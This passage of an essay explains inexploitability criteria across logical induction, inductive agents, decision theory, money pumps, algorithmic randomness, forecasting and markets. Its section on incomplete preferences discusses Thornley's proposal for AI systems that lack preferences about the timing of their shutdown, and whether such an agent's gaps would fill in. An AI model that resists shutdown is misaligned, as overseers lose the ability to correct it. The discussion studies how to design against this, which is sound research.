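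Some of this slowness is unavoidable. If a reasoner could calculate its own prices in polynomial time, a trader could too. For each day's version of χ, the trader would know beforehand whether the price would be below $0.50, and so whether χ was true. It could then order a fixed number of shares, which the continuity rule allows, and gain about fifty cents or more each time. So no logical inductor can calculate its prices in polynomial time, and its computing power, though limited, must exceed that of every trader it has to withstand.

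The criterion also doesn't cover decisions. The algorithm sets prices but never chooses an action, and it can't direct its effort towards the questions that matter most, as a mathematician with a deadline can. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it hasn't proved or disproved. The survey includes a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate too. If FairBot runs out of time without a proof, it can't distinguish an opponent who will probably cooperate from one who almost certainly won't. A logical inductor could supply a probability, but FairBot would still need a rule for acting on it.

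## Can the criterion be extended from beliefs to choices?

Choices are harder to check than beliefs, because Mr B only learns the value of the option he picks. Ms A can settle a bet on a football match regardless of what Mr B does. But if he always takes the bus, he never learns how long the tram would have taken, so his estimate of the tram's journey time can stay wrong forever.

This causes trouble when a logical inductor is used to make decisions. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers a program that must output 5 or 10 and receives a tenth of that number as its reward. It uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate its reward for each output, then outputs 5 if the estimate for 5 is higher and 10 otherwise. It should learn to output 10. But suppose the prices imply that outputting 10 would earn no reward. The program then outputs 5,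 and every bet on what happens if it outputs 10 is void. Traders neither lose money for being wrong about 10 nor gain it for being right, so the mistake can last.

The program could settle some of those bets by occasionally outputting a random number. Oesterheld and colleagues think it odd to require a rational agent to randomize, so they use a different approach.

### Promises and tests

In their theory, an agent faces a finite set of options in each round, picks one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward, known or unknown, to the options the agent did not pick. The agent aims for the best reward in the current round and ignores later rounds.

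Along with each choice, the agent states an estimate of its reward. A *hypothesis* is a rule that produces the same two things in each round, a recommended option and a promised reward. The theory judges an agent against some class of hypotheses, typically all those that a program can compute within a certain time limit. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** Take the agent's estimates minus its rewards, averaged over all rounds so far. For every positive margin, however small, this average must eventually stay below the margin.
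- **Coverage.** The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent estimates. A *test set* is a set of rounds in which the agent picked what the hypothesis recommended, and the hypothesis's *record* is the sum of rewards minus promises over those rounds. For every hypothesis in the class, either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or it has a test set on which its record, read off in the rounds of rejection, falls without limit.

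Each condition is easy to meet alone, since an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates and an agent that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis. Meeting both restricts what the agent does. Suppose one option always pays $0.60, and a hypothesis recommends it and promises $0.60. The hypothesis's record can never fall below zero, so the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates are at least $0.60, so the agent must earn at least $0.60 on average to avoid overestimating.

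Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction. Every hypothesis has an account, and in each round each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every account also receives a small allowance in each round.

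Suppose the left door always pays $0.60 and the right door always pays $0.20. An accurate hypothesis recommends the left door and predicts $0.60, while an inflated one recommends the right door and predicts $0.90. Each hypothesis starts with $1 in its account and, after each round, receives an allowance of ten cents divided by the round number.

| Round | Balance of the inflated hypothesis | Winning bid | Door and reward |
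|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.90 (inflated) | Right, $0.20 |
| 2 to 11 | Rises from $0.40 to $0.59 | $0.60 (accurate) | Left, $0.60 |
| 12 | Just over $0.60 | Just over $0.60 (inflated) | Right, $0.20 |
| 13 to 628 | Rises from $0.21 to just under $0.60 | $0.60 (accurate) | Left, $0.60 |
| 629 | Just over $0.60 | Just over $0.60 (inflated) | Right, $0.20 |

The inflated hypothesis next wins around round 34,300. The allowances shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the hypothesis can always eventually afford another test. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by $0.70, which is the agent's reason for rejecting it. By round 1,000 the agent has overestimated by a total of about $1.50, or 0.15 cents a round.

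The general proof works the same way. No account ever goes below zero, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total of the allowances, and the allowances are small enough that their average per round approaches zero. If the agent rejected a hypothesis infinitely often but stopped testing it, the allowances would eventually lift the hypothesis's balance above $1. The hypothesis could then bid its full promise and would win the next time it promised more than all the others. The construction works for any list of hypotheses that a program can generate, and for any sequence of options and rewards. It needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves.

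The agent does need more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, it could promise a reward of 1 and always recommend an option the agent won't choose. The agent would then reject the hypothesis repeatedly without ever testing it. As with logical induction, an agent can withstand only opponents that can't fully predict it.

### In what sense is a hypothesis an exploiter?

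When the agent opened the right-hand door, it earned $0.40 less than it could have, but the inflated hypothesis gained nothing, because hypotheses don't take money from the agent. The agent fails if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates and those promises either hold up in tests or are never tested. In that case, the agent may be passing up rewards. This is closer to de Finetti's scoring rule, where a forecaster fails if other numbers would have done better, than to his betting game.

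When somebody is paying the rewards, that person can be a real exploiter. If the agent kept opening the right-hand door, whoever funds the doors would save $0.40 a round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent can't keep losing money this way at a steady rate. If an efficient hypothesis can identify, in every round, an option guaranteed to pay at least some amount, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. They interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. They prove a similar result for options whose payoffs depend on something unpredictable, such as remote digits of π, with the average payoff in place of the guarantee.

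The immunity is weaker than a logical inductor's. The agent loses $0.40 each time it tests the inflated hypothesis, and it never stops testing, so its total loss grows without limit. The criterion allows this because the tests become so rare that the average loss per round goes to zero. The criterion also doesn't require the agent to have coherent beliefs in the sense of the previous section, and it is an open question whether it can be strengthened to do so.

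The more usual test of such learners is low *regret*, where regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by following some alternative. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this test with a problem in which the environment predicts the agent's choice. One option pays $0.50. The other pays $1 if the agent's program picks the first option on this very problem, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always takes the $0.50 has a regret of $0.50 each time, although it could never have collected the $1. An agent that meets their own criterion takes the $0.50 in nearly all rounds, because the hypothesis that promises $0.50 is always right and the one that promises $1 is always wrong.

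In another of their examples, minimizing regret means earning as little as possible. Let p be the probability that the agent picks option X. Option X pays ¼ + p/2, and option Y pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always picks X earns $0.75 but has regret, because Y would have paid $1. An agent that always picks Y earns only $0.25 but has no regret, because X would have paid the same. Some decision theorists would still pick Y, but it is hard to see why a designer would want a program that does.

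The theory needs promises because an agent that followed whichever rule had earned most might test one rule in good times and another in bad times. Suppose the options are $0.20 and $0.40 when the agent tests a rule that always takes the largest sum, and $0.60 and $0.90 when it tests a worse rule. The worse rule takes $0.60 and looks better than the good rule, which earned $0.40. Promises correct for this because the good rule promises $0.40 in the poor rounds and $0.90 in the rich ones, and earns what it promises in both.

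### Two agents in a game

The correction has limits when the environment contains another agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each receives $0.70 if both cooperate and $0.30 if both defect, while a lone defector receives $1 and the other player nothing. Defecting pays $0.30 more whatever the other player does, so learners that minimize regret end up defecting.

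Boundedly rational inductive agents need not. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, named after a family of results about which outcomes are possible in repeated games. A player's guaranteed amount is the most they can be sure of getting from one fixed option. Here it is $0.30, from defecting. For any pattern of play, coordinated or not, that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts on average, some pair of inductive agents settles into a pattern as close to it as we like. Conversely, every inductive agent averages at least its guaranteed amount in the long run, provided the class of hypotheses it considers includes the simplest ones.

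To see how cooperation can survive, suppose both agents estimate $0.60 in every round and cooperate in 98% of rounds. They average at least $0.686, so neither overestimates. In the remaining rounds, picked at random, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than $0.60 while the other defects, which hurts the tester most. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises $0.90 earns only $0.30 in every test, so its total earnings fall further and further below what it promised, without limit, and the agent may go on rejecting it. Neither agent tests it in the 98% of rounds where it would have earned $1.

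This works only because the hypotheses can't identify the test rounds. A hypothesis that could identify them would promise nothing in those rounds and $0.90 in the others. Its record would never fall, and the agent would fail the criterion. The theorem also shows only that some pairs cooperate. Those pairs have to coordinate their test rounds, and other pairs that meet the same criterion defect almost all the time. So we can't infer much about how an agent will treat another agent like itself from the fact that it meets the criterion.

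### A seller who predicts the buyer

Someone who can predict choices can also make money from people who follow causal decision theory, an accepted theory of rational choice. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. Mr B may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both think her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

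Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing money, so it is worth $0.75 on average. He pays $1 for it, so he expects to lose $0.25 and would do better not to buy.

*Causal decision theory* recommends buying. It tells an agent to judge an option by what it would cause and to treat as fixed whatever the choice can't affect, which here includes yesterday's prediction. Since the seller predicted at most one purchase, at least one box contains $3. So before Mr B takes his own choice into account, his probabilities for the two boxes being full add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least ½. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, a profit of $0.50 or more. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty.

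*Evidential decision theory* judges an option by how things are likely to be given that the agent picks it, so it recommends refusing. The two theories also disagree about Newcomb's problem. In this problem, one box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 only if an accurate predictor foresaw that the agent would take the closed box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed one.

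The seller can make the expected loss certain by visiting Mr B on Monday, after making her prediction, and offering to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. Mr B can't bind himself to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. He knows he will buy one and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. The seller doesn't need to know more than he does, because a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and she could sell them without looking inside. A rule that bookmakers may know no more than the agent therefore doesn't protect him. Abram Demski's note *Dutch-Booking CDT* argues more generally that a bookmaker can exploit causal decision theorists when their causal expectations differ from their conditional ones.

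### Is the seller an unfair test?

Critics of causal decision theory complain that its adherents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists have long replied that the predictor rewards irrationality, so ending up poorer there doesn't show that they chose irrationally. Schwarz, for example, holds that taking both boxes is rational, even though most people who irrationally take one end up with a million dollars.

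Oesterheld and Conitzer accept part of this. Any decision theory will earn less than a rival in a situation that pays people for using the rival, so no theory can earn the most in every situation. But their buyer hands over money he could have kept, rather than just missing a prize reserved for people who use another theory, and anyone able to predict him has a reason to make the offer.

A causal theorist can still say that refusing is a mistake. When the seller correctly predicts a refusal, both boxes contain $3, so the person who refuses passes up a $2 profit. But people who buy a box for this reason lose $0.25 on average, whereas people who refuse lose nothing.

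Such a seller could plausibly exist, because she needs to predict only slightly better than chance. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A causal buyer values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but she pays out only $0.945 on average. Results from programs that play rock-paper-scissors against people suggest that most people are at least this predictable. One such program had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a program that uses no randomness, a seller with its code can predict it perfectly.

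Mr B could do better by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict to choose a box. The box he picks would contain $3 at least half the time, so he would make at least $0.50 on average. Causal decision theory permits this when the boxes look equally good to him, but never requires it. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees him take out a coin. He would then lose money by tossing it, so he buys a box without tossing it. Whether he is exploitable therefore depends on whether she can predict him, whether he may randomize, and whether she can see him do it.

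Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider repairs to the theory. One is to choose a whole plan on Monday and follow it. This avoids the $0.20 fee, because refusing everything beats paying it, but a buyer who faces only the Tuesday offer still buys. Another is to let Mr B hold several probability distributions at once, including one on which the left box is probably empty and one on which the right box is. If he judges each purchase by the distribution that is worst for it, he refuses both boxes here and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One could instead defend the Monday payment by arguing that choosing at different times involves different perspectives. There is a good reason for such a shift in Newcomb's problem, because the agent loses influence over the money once the predictor has observed them, but nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday here.

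They call the case a "devastating counterexample" to the orthodox theory. It is a serious counterexample for anyone who accepts Dutch books as a test of belief. Someone who thinks predictors have no place in a test of rationality will be less impressed, but they need a reason for excluding this seller that doesn't amount to saying her victims reason well.

### Must an agent be able to compare everything?

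Exploiters play a different role in the dispute over *completeness*, the axiom of expected utility theory that requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose Mr B owns a painting and can't decide how it compares with a violin, even when a dollar is added to either one. If he were indifferent, the extra dollar would make him prefer the option it was added to. He therefore has a *preferential gap*, which violates completeness.

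Ms A offers Mr B the violin for his painting. He doesn't prefer the painting, so he may accept. She then offers to swap back for a $1 charge. He doesn't prefer the violin to the painting less a dollar, so he may accept again, which leaves him with the same painting and a dollar poorer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson calls this scheme non-forcing, because Mr B may stop after the first swap, and then Ms A has only traded a violin for a painting.

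Gustafsson therefore constructs a scheme that is meant to compel him. Mr B starts with the painting and knows that four offers are coming, the last three only if he refuses the ones before:

1. Pay $1, keep the painting, and hear no more offers.
2. Pay $2, keep the painting, and hear no more offers.
3. Swap the painting for the violin.
4. Swap the painting for the violin and pay $1.

If he refuses all four offers, he keeps the painting without paying anything. Gustafsson has him reason backwards from the last offer, using a rule of precaution that forbids a course if it may lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything he prefers to it. At the fourth offer he has no preference, so he might accept or refuse. Refusing the third could therefore leave him with the violin less a dollar, which is worse than the violin, and couldn't get him anything he prefers to the violin,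 so he would accept it. The second offer is then in effect a choice between the painting less $2 and the violin, and again he might accept or refuse. Refusing the first could therefore leave him with the painting less $2, and couldn't get him anything he prefers to the painting less $1, so he pays the dollar.

Much depends on this argument, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other main axioms of expected utility theory rely on completeness.

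The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that Mr B can avoid exploitation by never choosing an option he likes less than one he turned down earlier. If he has refused the violin, he won't later accept the violin less a dollar, and if he has refused to pay $1 for the painting, he won't later pay $2. He can then refuse every offer, or take the violin at the third offer, without losing anything.

Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against a preference, if the agent has transitive strict preferences and knows which offers are coming. Suppose the policy required Mr B to take a worse option over a better one. It would rule out the better option only if that option were worse than something he had already turned down. By transitivity, the worse option would also be worse than what he turned down. Everything left to him would then be worse than that earlier option, and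 he would have foreseen this and not turned the earlier option down.

Gustafsson's argument excludes the policy by assuming *decision-tree separability*, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still open. Once the painting is no longer on offer at its old price, the fact that Mr B could have kept it is a sunk cost, and Gustafsson sees no reason for it to matter. This is less persuasive here than it would be for someone about to put more money into a failing investment, because Mr B has no preference between the remaining options and would use his past choices only to break the tie.

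The assumption matters for other money pumps too. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online essay, applies the point to circular preferences like those of the professor with three contracts. Someone who foresees the whole series of trades can avoid a loss by making a plan and sticking to it, even if that means refusing a swap they would otherwise want. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against the preference you have at the time. This objection has some force against that plan, but not against Thornley's policy, which never requires such a choice. If agents may follow any plan, even those with circular preferences can avoid losing money to a money pump, so a criterion of this kind has to specify which policies an agent may use.

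### Does the policy fill the gaps?

Some of Thornley's critics accept that the policy works but say that, if only behaviour counts, it makes the agent's preferences complete. An agent that swaps its painting for a violin and then refuses to swap back at a loss behaves just like one that values the two equally. Other critics add that anyone who can build a capable agent with gaps in its preferences could build a similar one without them, which would probably be simpler.

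Petersen formalizes the idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent may pick any plan it now finds acceptable, unless it preferred another of the now-acceptable plans at an earlier stage. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss that its preferences merely permit. When there is no uncertainty, even a short-sighted agent with gaps in its preferences can be unexploitable, provided those preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Being opportunistic requires the choice rule as well. Without it, an agent that reasons backwards in the usual way for such preferences can still end up with a dominated plan.

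Petersen proves that an agent that follows the rule and picks its favourite plan afresh at each step avoids dominated plans, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Predictors break that condition, since they act on what the agent is going to do. An agent that follows the rule and reasons backwards avoids dominated plans even then. These results don't refute Gustafsson, who would reject the rule for the same reason as Thornley's policy, but they show that if agents may use the rule, gaps alone need not lead them to dominated plans.

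Thornley wanted agents to have preference gaps as part of a proposal for AI systems that would not resist being shut down. Such a system must have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so it matters whether repeated choices would gradually fill the gaps. Petersen argues that repeated choices would not fill them when the agent can foresee the options. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but it would have been just as content to go to the water. For options that the agent had never thought of, Petersen proves only that the gaps can close only so far.

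In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objects that the agent has just filled all the gaps in its preferences at the start. Once it has picked a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete, and its actions are what matter for shutdown. Petersen replies that a choice doesn't reveal a preference so easily. Offered a painting, the same painting plus a dollar, and a violin, the agent may take the violin today and the painting plus a dollar tomorrow. An observer might detect the gap by repeating the choice, but not by watching a single run. Ms A gets no money from the agent in either case.

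## Where is the same idea used without any talk of what one ought to do?

Mathematicians who study randomness, statisticians who test forecasts and economists who study markets all use definitions with the same form as an inexploitability criterion. Something passes if no opponent in a specified class can win money from it. If that form implied a norm, we would expect to find the norm in these fields too.

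### Coin tosses that no gambler can beat

Suppose someone reports twenty coin tosses that alternated between heads and tails, starting with heads. Few people would believe the coin was fair, although a fair coin is just as likely to produce this sequence as any other sequence of twenty. In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed a definition of randomness that excludes such patterns. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) explains its two requirements. The proportion of heads must settle down to a limit, and it must have the same limit in every subsequence that a *selection rule* picks out, where a selection rule decides whether to include each toss by looking only at the earlier ones. The alternating sequence fails because a rule that takes every second toss picks out only tails.

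In the 1930s Jean Ville tried to improve this definition by replacing the selection rules with gamblers (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009, *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*). Suppose Ms A starts with $1. Before each toss she may bet any amount up to what she has on heads or tails, at even odds. She skips the first toss, then always bets half her money that the next toss will differ from the last one.

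| First three tosses | Ms A's money after them |
|---|---|
| HTH or THT | $2.25 |
| HTT or THH | $0.75 |
| HHT or TTH | $0.75 |
| HHH or TTT | $0.25 |

With a fair coin, the four rows are equally likely, and the average is $1. The amounts also balance at every step. After HT she has $1.50, which is the average of the $2.25 and $0.75 she could have after the next toss. Ville used the word *martingale* for any assignment of money to runs of tosses that balances this way. With a fair coin, her chance of multiplying her starting money by 100 is at most 1 in 100, whatever martingale she follows. But on the alternating sequence she wins every bet and has about $2,217 after twenty tosses.

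Under Ville's definition, a sequence is random relative to a class of martingales if none of them makes unlimited gains on it. Ms A, the bettor, can never lose more than her $1, so the winning condition closely resembles the one in logical induction. The difference is that Ville's definition classifies sequences using fixed odds, while in logical induction the theorems are fixed and the prices are classified.

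The class has to leave some gamblers out. For any sequence, some strategy happens to bet on the right side every time, so if all strategies count, no sequence is random. But if we can number the strategies one, two, three and so on, plenty of random sequences remain. We can number computer programs this way, so computable strategies are a natural choice.

A larger class gives a stricter notion of randomness. For any numbered list of selection rules, Ville constructed a sequence that satisfies them all but in which tails never outnumber heads at any point. *Randomness* (2015), a comparison of quantum and classical randomness, remarks that such a sequence seems "far too regular to be called random". A gambler who knows about the bias can get rich on it. If the lead of heads grows without limit, she bets $1 on heads every time. Otherwise, there is some value that the lead keeps returning to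 and, after a certain toss, never falls below. From then on, whenever the lead is at that value, the next toss has to be heads, so she can safely bet everything. She doesn't know the value or the toss, so she divides her dollar among infinitely many strategies, one for each possibility, and the right one makes unlimited gains. Garrabrant and colleagues pool their traders into a single firm in much the same way.

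Claus-Peter Schnorr brought computation into Ville's theory around 1970. One class he studied contains the martingales for which a program can calculate Ms A's money to any precision. A larger class adds those for which a program can only produce better and better underestimates. Schnorr proved that the larger class gives exactly the definition of randomness that Per Martin-Löf had published in 1966 without mentioning gamblers. He also proved that some sequences withstand the smaller class but not the larger one. He preferred a smaller class, because he saw no reason to admit a gambler whose money a program can approximate from below but not from above. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) describes his alternatives as more constructive than Martin-Löf's definition.

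Digits that are random for weak gamblers can be completely predictable for strong ones. Von Mises remarked that the fifth decimals in a table of logarithms of the numbers up to 10,000 look roughly like a random sequence, but anyone who can calculate logarithms would win every bet on them.

Nobody says that a sequence ought to be random. A casino owner who wants random sequences and a clockmaker who wants regular ones can both use Ville's definition. When Schnorr complained that the larger class fitted the idea of randomness badly, he was criticizing a definition, not any sequence.

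### Betting against a forecaster

It may be unsurprising that nobody says what a sequence of coin tosses ought to do, since it can't choose. But *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes a version of Ville's game for forecasters, who can choose what to say. Each day Mr B announces a probability p of rain. Ms A then buys or sells as many tickets as she likes at price p, each paying $1 if it rains, provided she can't end up in debt. Her money measures how badly his forecasts fit the weather.

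Glenn Shafer turns this game into a general method for statistics in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019). A researcher who doubts a set of probabilities bets against them, and the factor by which the researcher's money grows measures the strength of the evidence against them. Suppose Mr B forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day and Ms A suspects the chance is 80%. Each day she puts 80 cents of every dollar she has on rain and 20 cents on no rain. At his prices, each dollar becomes $1.60 if it rains and $0.40 if it doesn't, which are the ratios of her probabilities to his (0.8/0.5 and 0.2/0.5). If it rains on eight days out of ten, her $1 becomes $6.87. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and a factor of 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive.

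If Mr B's probabilities are right, the chance that she ever reaches $100 is at most 1%. Statisticians call this result Ville's inequality. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the inequality is central to constructing sequential tests, in which researchers examine the data as they arrive. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level is also a bet of this kind. The researcher pays $1 and receives $20 if the result falls in a region that has a 5% chance under the hypothesis, and nothing otherwise.

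Shafer writes that this use of betting "is not a chapter in decision theory". Ms A bets only to make a point, so her stake can be so small that she doesn't care about losing it. If she gets rich, either she was lucky or Mr B's probabilities were wrong, though he may still have done as well as anyone could with the information he had.

Shafer's method doesn't specify which bet to place. In *There are natural scores*, Greenland (2021) asks for examples in which a study's goals justify one way of scoring the evidence over the uncountably many others that the mathematics allows. This is a practical demand on researchers and implies nothing about how Mr B should form his opinions.

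### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. A calibrated forecaster can still miss simple patterns. If wet and dry days alternate, someone who forecasts 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, even though they could predict each day's weather from the day before.

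In the 1980s the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a stricter standard, which applies von Mises's selection rules to forecasts. The forecasts must match the frequency of rain on every subsequence of days that a computable rule can pick out in advance. The person who always says 50% now fails, because a rule can pick out the days that follow a dry day, and the frequency of rain on those days isn't 50%. If two forecasters use computable methods and both meet Dawid's standard, their forecasts must converge in the long run. If one of them kept giving forecasts at least ten percentage points higher than the other's, a rule could pick out those days, and the frequency of rain on them couldn't match both sets of forecasts.

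But no method without randomness can guarantee even ordinary calibration. Dawid imagined weather in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so the frequency of rain on days with a given forecast never matches that forecast.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing forecasts partly at random. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that this lets a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather become calibrated, whatever the weather does. The result holds even if the weather depends on the forecaster's method and past forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on today's random choice. One explanation uses a trick that *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) credits to later work by Foster.

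Suppose Mr B uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. If he has never used one of them, or its record so far is exactly right, he uses it today. Otherwise, it must have rained too often on his 0% days and too seldom on his 100% days. So there must be two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, with too much rain after the lower one and too little after the higher one. If it rains today, his record gets worse if he said 40% and better if he said 50%, and if it stays dry, the reverse happens. He picks one of the two at random, with odds that make these effects almost cancel on average, whether or not it rains. In the long run, his records are accurate to within roughly the gap between neighbouring forecasts, which he can make as small as he likes.

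Mr B doesn't need to randomize if Ms A's bets vary continuously with his forecast. In *Defensive Forecasting*, a method first published in 2005, Ms A announces each day how many tickets she would buy or sell at every possible price. Mr B then picks a price at which she wouldn't trade, or 0% or 100% if no such price exists, as Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does for a single sentence. She never makes money, whatever the weather.

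The method turns any continuous test into a forecaster that passes it. Vovk and colleagues ran a calibration-based version on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. During the random bits, its forecasts almost matched those of a standard rule that follows the running frequency of ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began and rose again when the ones began, staying near 50% for a while on the way up.

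Perdomo and Recht defend such methods as practical and underappreciated, and describe them as bookkeeping that corrects past mistakes. They also acknowledge that some tests are very easy to pass. If a test compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain, Mr B can pass it by forecasting 100% after every wet day and 0% after every dry one. Over 100 days, the sum of his forecasts will differ from the number of wet days by at most one.

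He can pass another of the tests they discuss without looking at any data. Suppose he has to name a temperature each day that the actual temperature will not exceed on 90% of days. He can name 1,000 degrees on nine days out of ten and minus 1,000 degrees on the tenth.

A larger set of tests prevents this. If the 90% figure must also hold among the days on which he names a high temperature, he fails, because the actual temperature on those days is always lower. Vovk and colleagues similarly let Ms A's bets depend on other information the forecaster has, such as yesterday's weather, since a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring it. Other methods in Perdomo and Recht's survey guarantee that the forecaster's average error will eventually be about as small as that of the best rule in some comparison class, such as a set of linear formulas. But the forecaster may still predict badly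 if every formula in the class does, and no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

Passing therefore shows only that no opponent in the class can exploit the forecasts. It is not evidence that the forecaster foresaw anything, especially if the forecaster knew the test in advance. A logical inductor also passes by bookkeeping, but its success means more than Mr B's trick with the thermometer because it resists a much larger class of exploiters.

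### Prices that no trader can beat

In 1978 the economist Michael Jensen defined a market as efficient relative to a body of information if nobody can make economic profits by trading on that information, meaning profits after trading costs and an allowance for risk. Suppose a company's shares cost $50 in the morning and jump to $55 the moment it announces a large contract at noon. People who trade on the announcement gain nothing, as efficiency relative to public information requires. But a director who knew about the contract that morning could have made $5 a share, so the market isn't efficient relative to everything that anyone knows.

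As with Ville's gamblers, the more information the traders have, the stricter the definition becomes. To test it, economists also need a theory of how much reward investors usually get for taking risks, which is another assumption about how markets work. The definition doesn't depend on whether people are right to want efficient markets.

Efficiency in this sense is a property of the market, not of any individual trader. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, similarly argue that *no-arbitrage*, the absence of riskless profits for an outsider, directly characterizes rationality at the level of the market. In their view, individuals appear to optimize only because they have adapted to the market.

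Suppose three people quote prices for a $1 rain ticket. The first will buy for up to $0.40 and sell for $0.70 or more. For the second, these prices are $0.50 and $0.80, and for the third, they are $0.30 and $0.60. Someone dealing with all three can sell a ticket to the second for $0.50 or buy one from the third for $0.60. Each person's two prices are $0.30 apart, but the market's are only $0.10 apart. Nau and McCardle treat the combined prices as those of a "representative agent", who has more definite opinions than any of the real people.

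If a fourth person offers $0.65 for a ticket, an outsider can buy one from the third person for $0.60 and sell it to the fourth for a sure gain of $0.05. Neither the third person nor the fourth is incoherent alone, just like the husband and wife in Christensen's example. But for Nau and McCardle, the two people's disagreement is a failure of the market, and trade tends to remove it.

Trade can make people agree on a price while their beliefs still differ. Suppose Mr B thinks rain is 50% likely, but he sells ice cream, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to him on a wet day as on a dry one. He will pay up to about $0.67 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, because at that price the $0.33 he gains if it rains, counted double, balances the $0.67 he loses if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain is 67% likely and has no stake in the weather will pay the same.

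Nau and McCardle call such prices *risk-neutral probabilities*. To find them, we multiply a person's probability for each outcome by how much an extra dollar would be worth to them in that outcome, then rescale the results to add up to 1. De Finetti worried that the changing value of money distorts the measurement of belief. Nau and McCardle see no need to separate belief from the value of money, since a market can be free of arbitrage even if nobody can tell what its members believe.

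Arbitrage can also fix the price of a contract without any estimate of how likely the outcomes are. In one example, a share costs $20 today and will be worth $36 next year if conditions are good and $12 if they are bad. The interest rate is 8%. A company can buy a licence that lets it wait until next year to decide whether to build a plant. The licence will be worth $67.68 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. An investor can get the same payoffs for $25.07 today by borrowing $31.33 and buying 2.82 shares. If anyone offered to buy or sell the licence at any other price, an investor could make a riskless profit by trading it against the shares and the loan.

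Nau and McCardle also suggest why people behave as if they were optimizing. People learn rules of thumb from one another, and arbitrageurs take money from those whose rules work badly, so "Bayesians are made, not born". Whether this happens is an empirical question. But Nau and McCardle still call no-arbitrage the fundamental principle of economic rationality, and they say it unifies normative decision theory with the theories of games and markets.

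Nau's later work also mixes description with advice. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, describes the theory of rational choice as "social physics" and derives its main results about individuals, games and markets from no-arbitrage. In the book's announcement, *New book* (2025), Nau explains that the book covers idealized versions of situations in which people routinely put their judgements into numbers, and doesn't try to model the psychology of decision-makers or explain their behaviour in laboratories. But Nau also offers a standard for handling money, "don't throw it away or allow your pocket to be picked". The theorems alone don't support this advice, because they establish only that riskless profits are absent exactly when suitable probabilities exist. Nau also acknowledges that in the real social and economic world "rational" means more than "consistent".

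### Where a norm could enter

These fields use the same form without an "ought", so the form alone can't make a criterion of rationality normative. The norm must come from something else, possibly the word "irrational". Calling a person irrational is usually a criticism, unlike calling a sequence non-random, so replacing "non-random" with "irrational" adds a criticism without changing the mathematics.

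Preferring one class of opponents to another can also involve a norm, but it doesn't have to. Schnorr preferred a smaller class of gamblers for reasons to do with the idea of randomness, and Greenland wanted a particular kind of bet for reasons to do with the goals of research. Neither choice depends on a view about how people ought to reason. Leaving out an opponent because a good reasoner could lose to it does depend on such a view.

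## Are incoherent agents in fact exploited, and can this be measured?

A purely descriptive inexploitability criterion still needs a use. It could help predict how agents will behave if exploitation pushes them towards coherence, and it could help measure how well an agent reasons if incoherent agents do worse.

### A prediction about advanced AI

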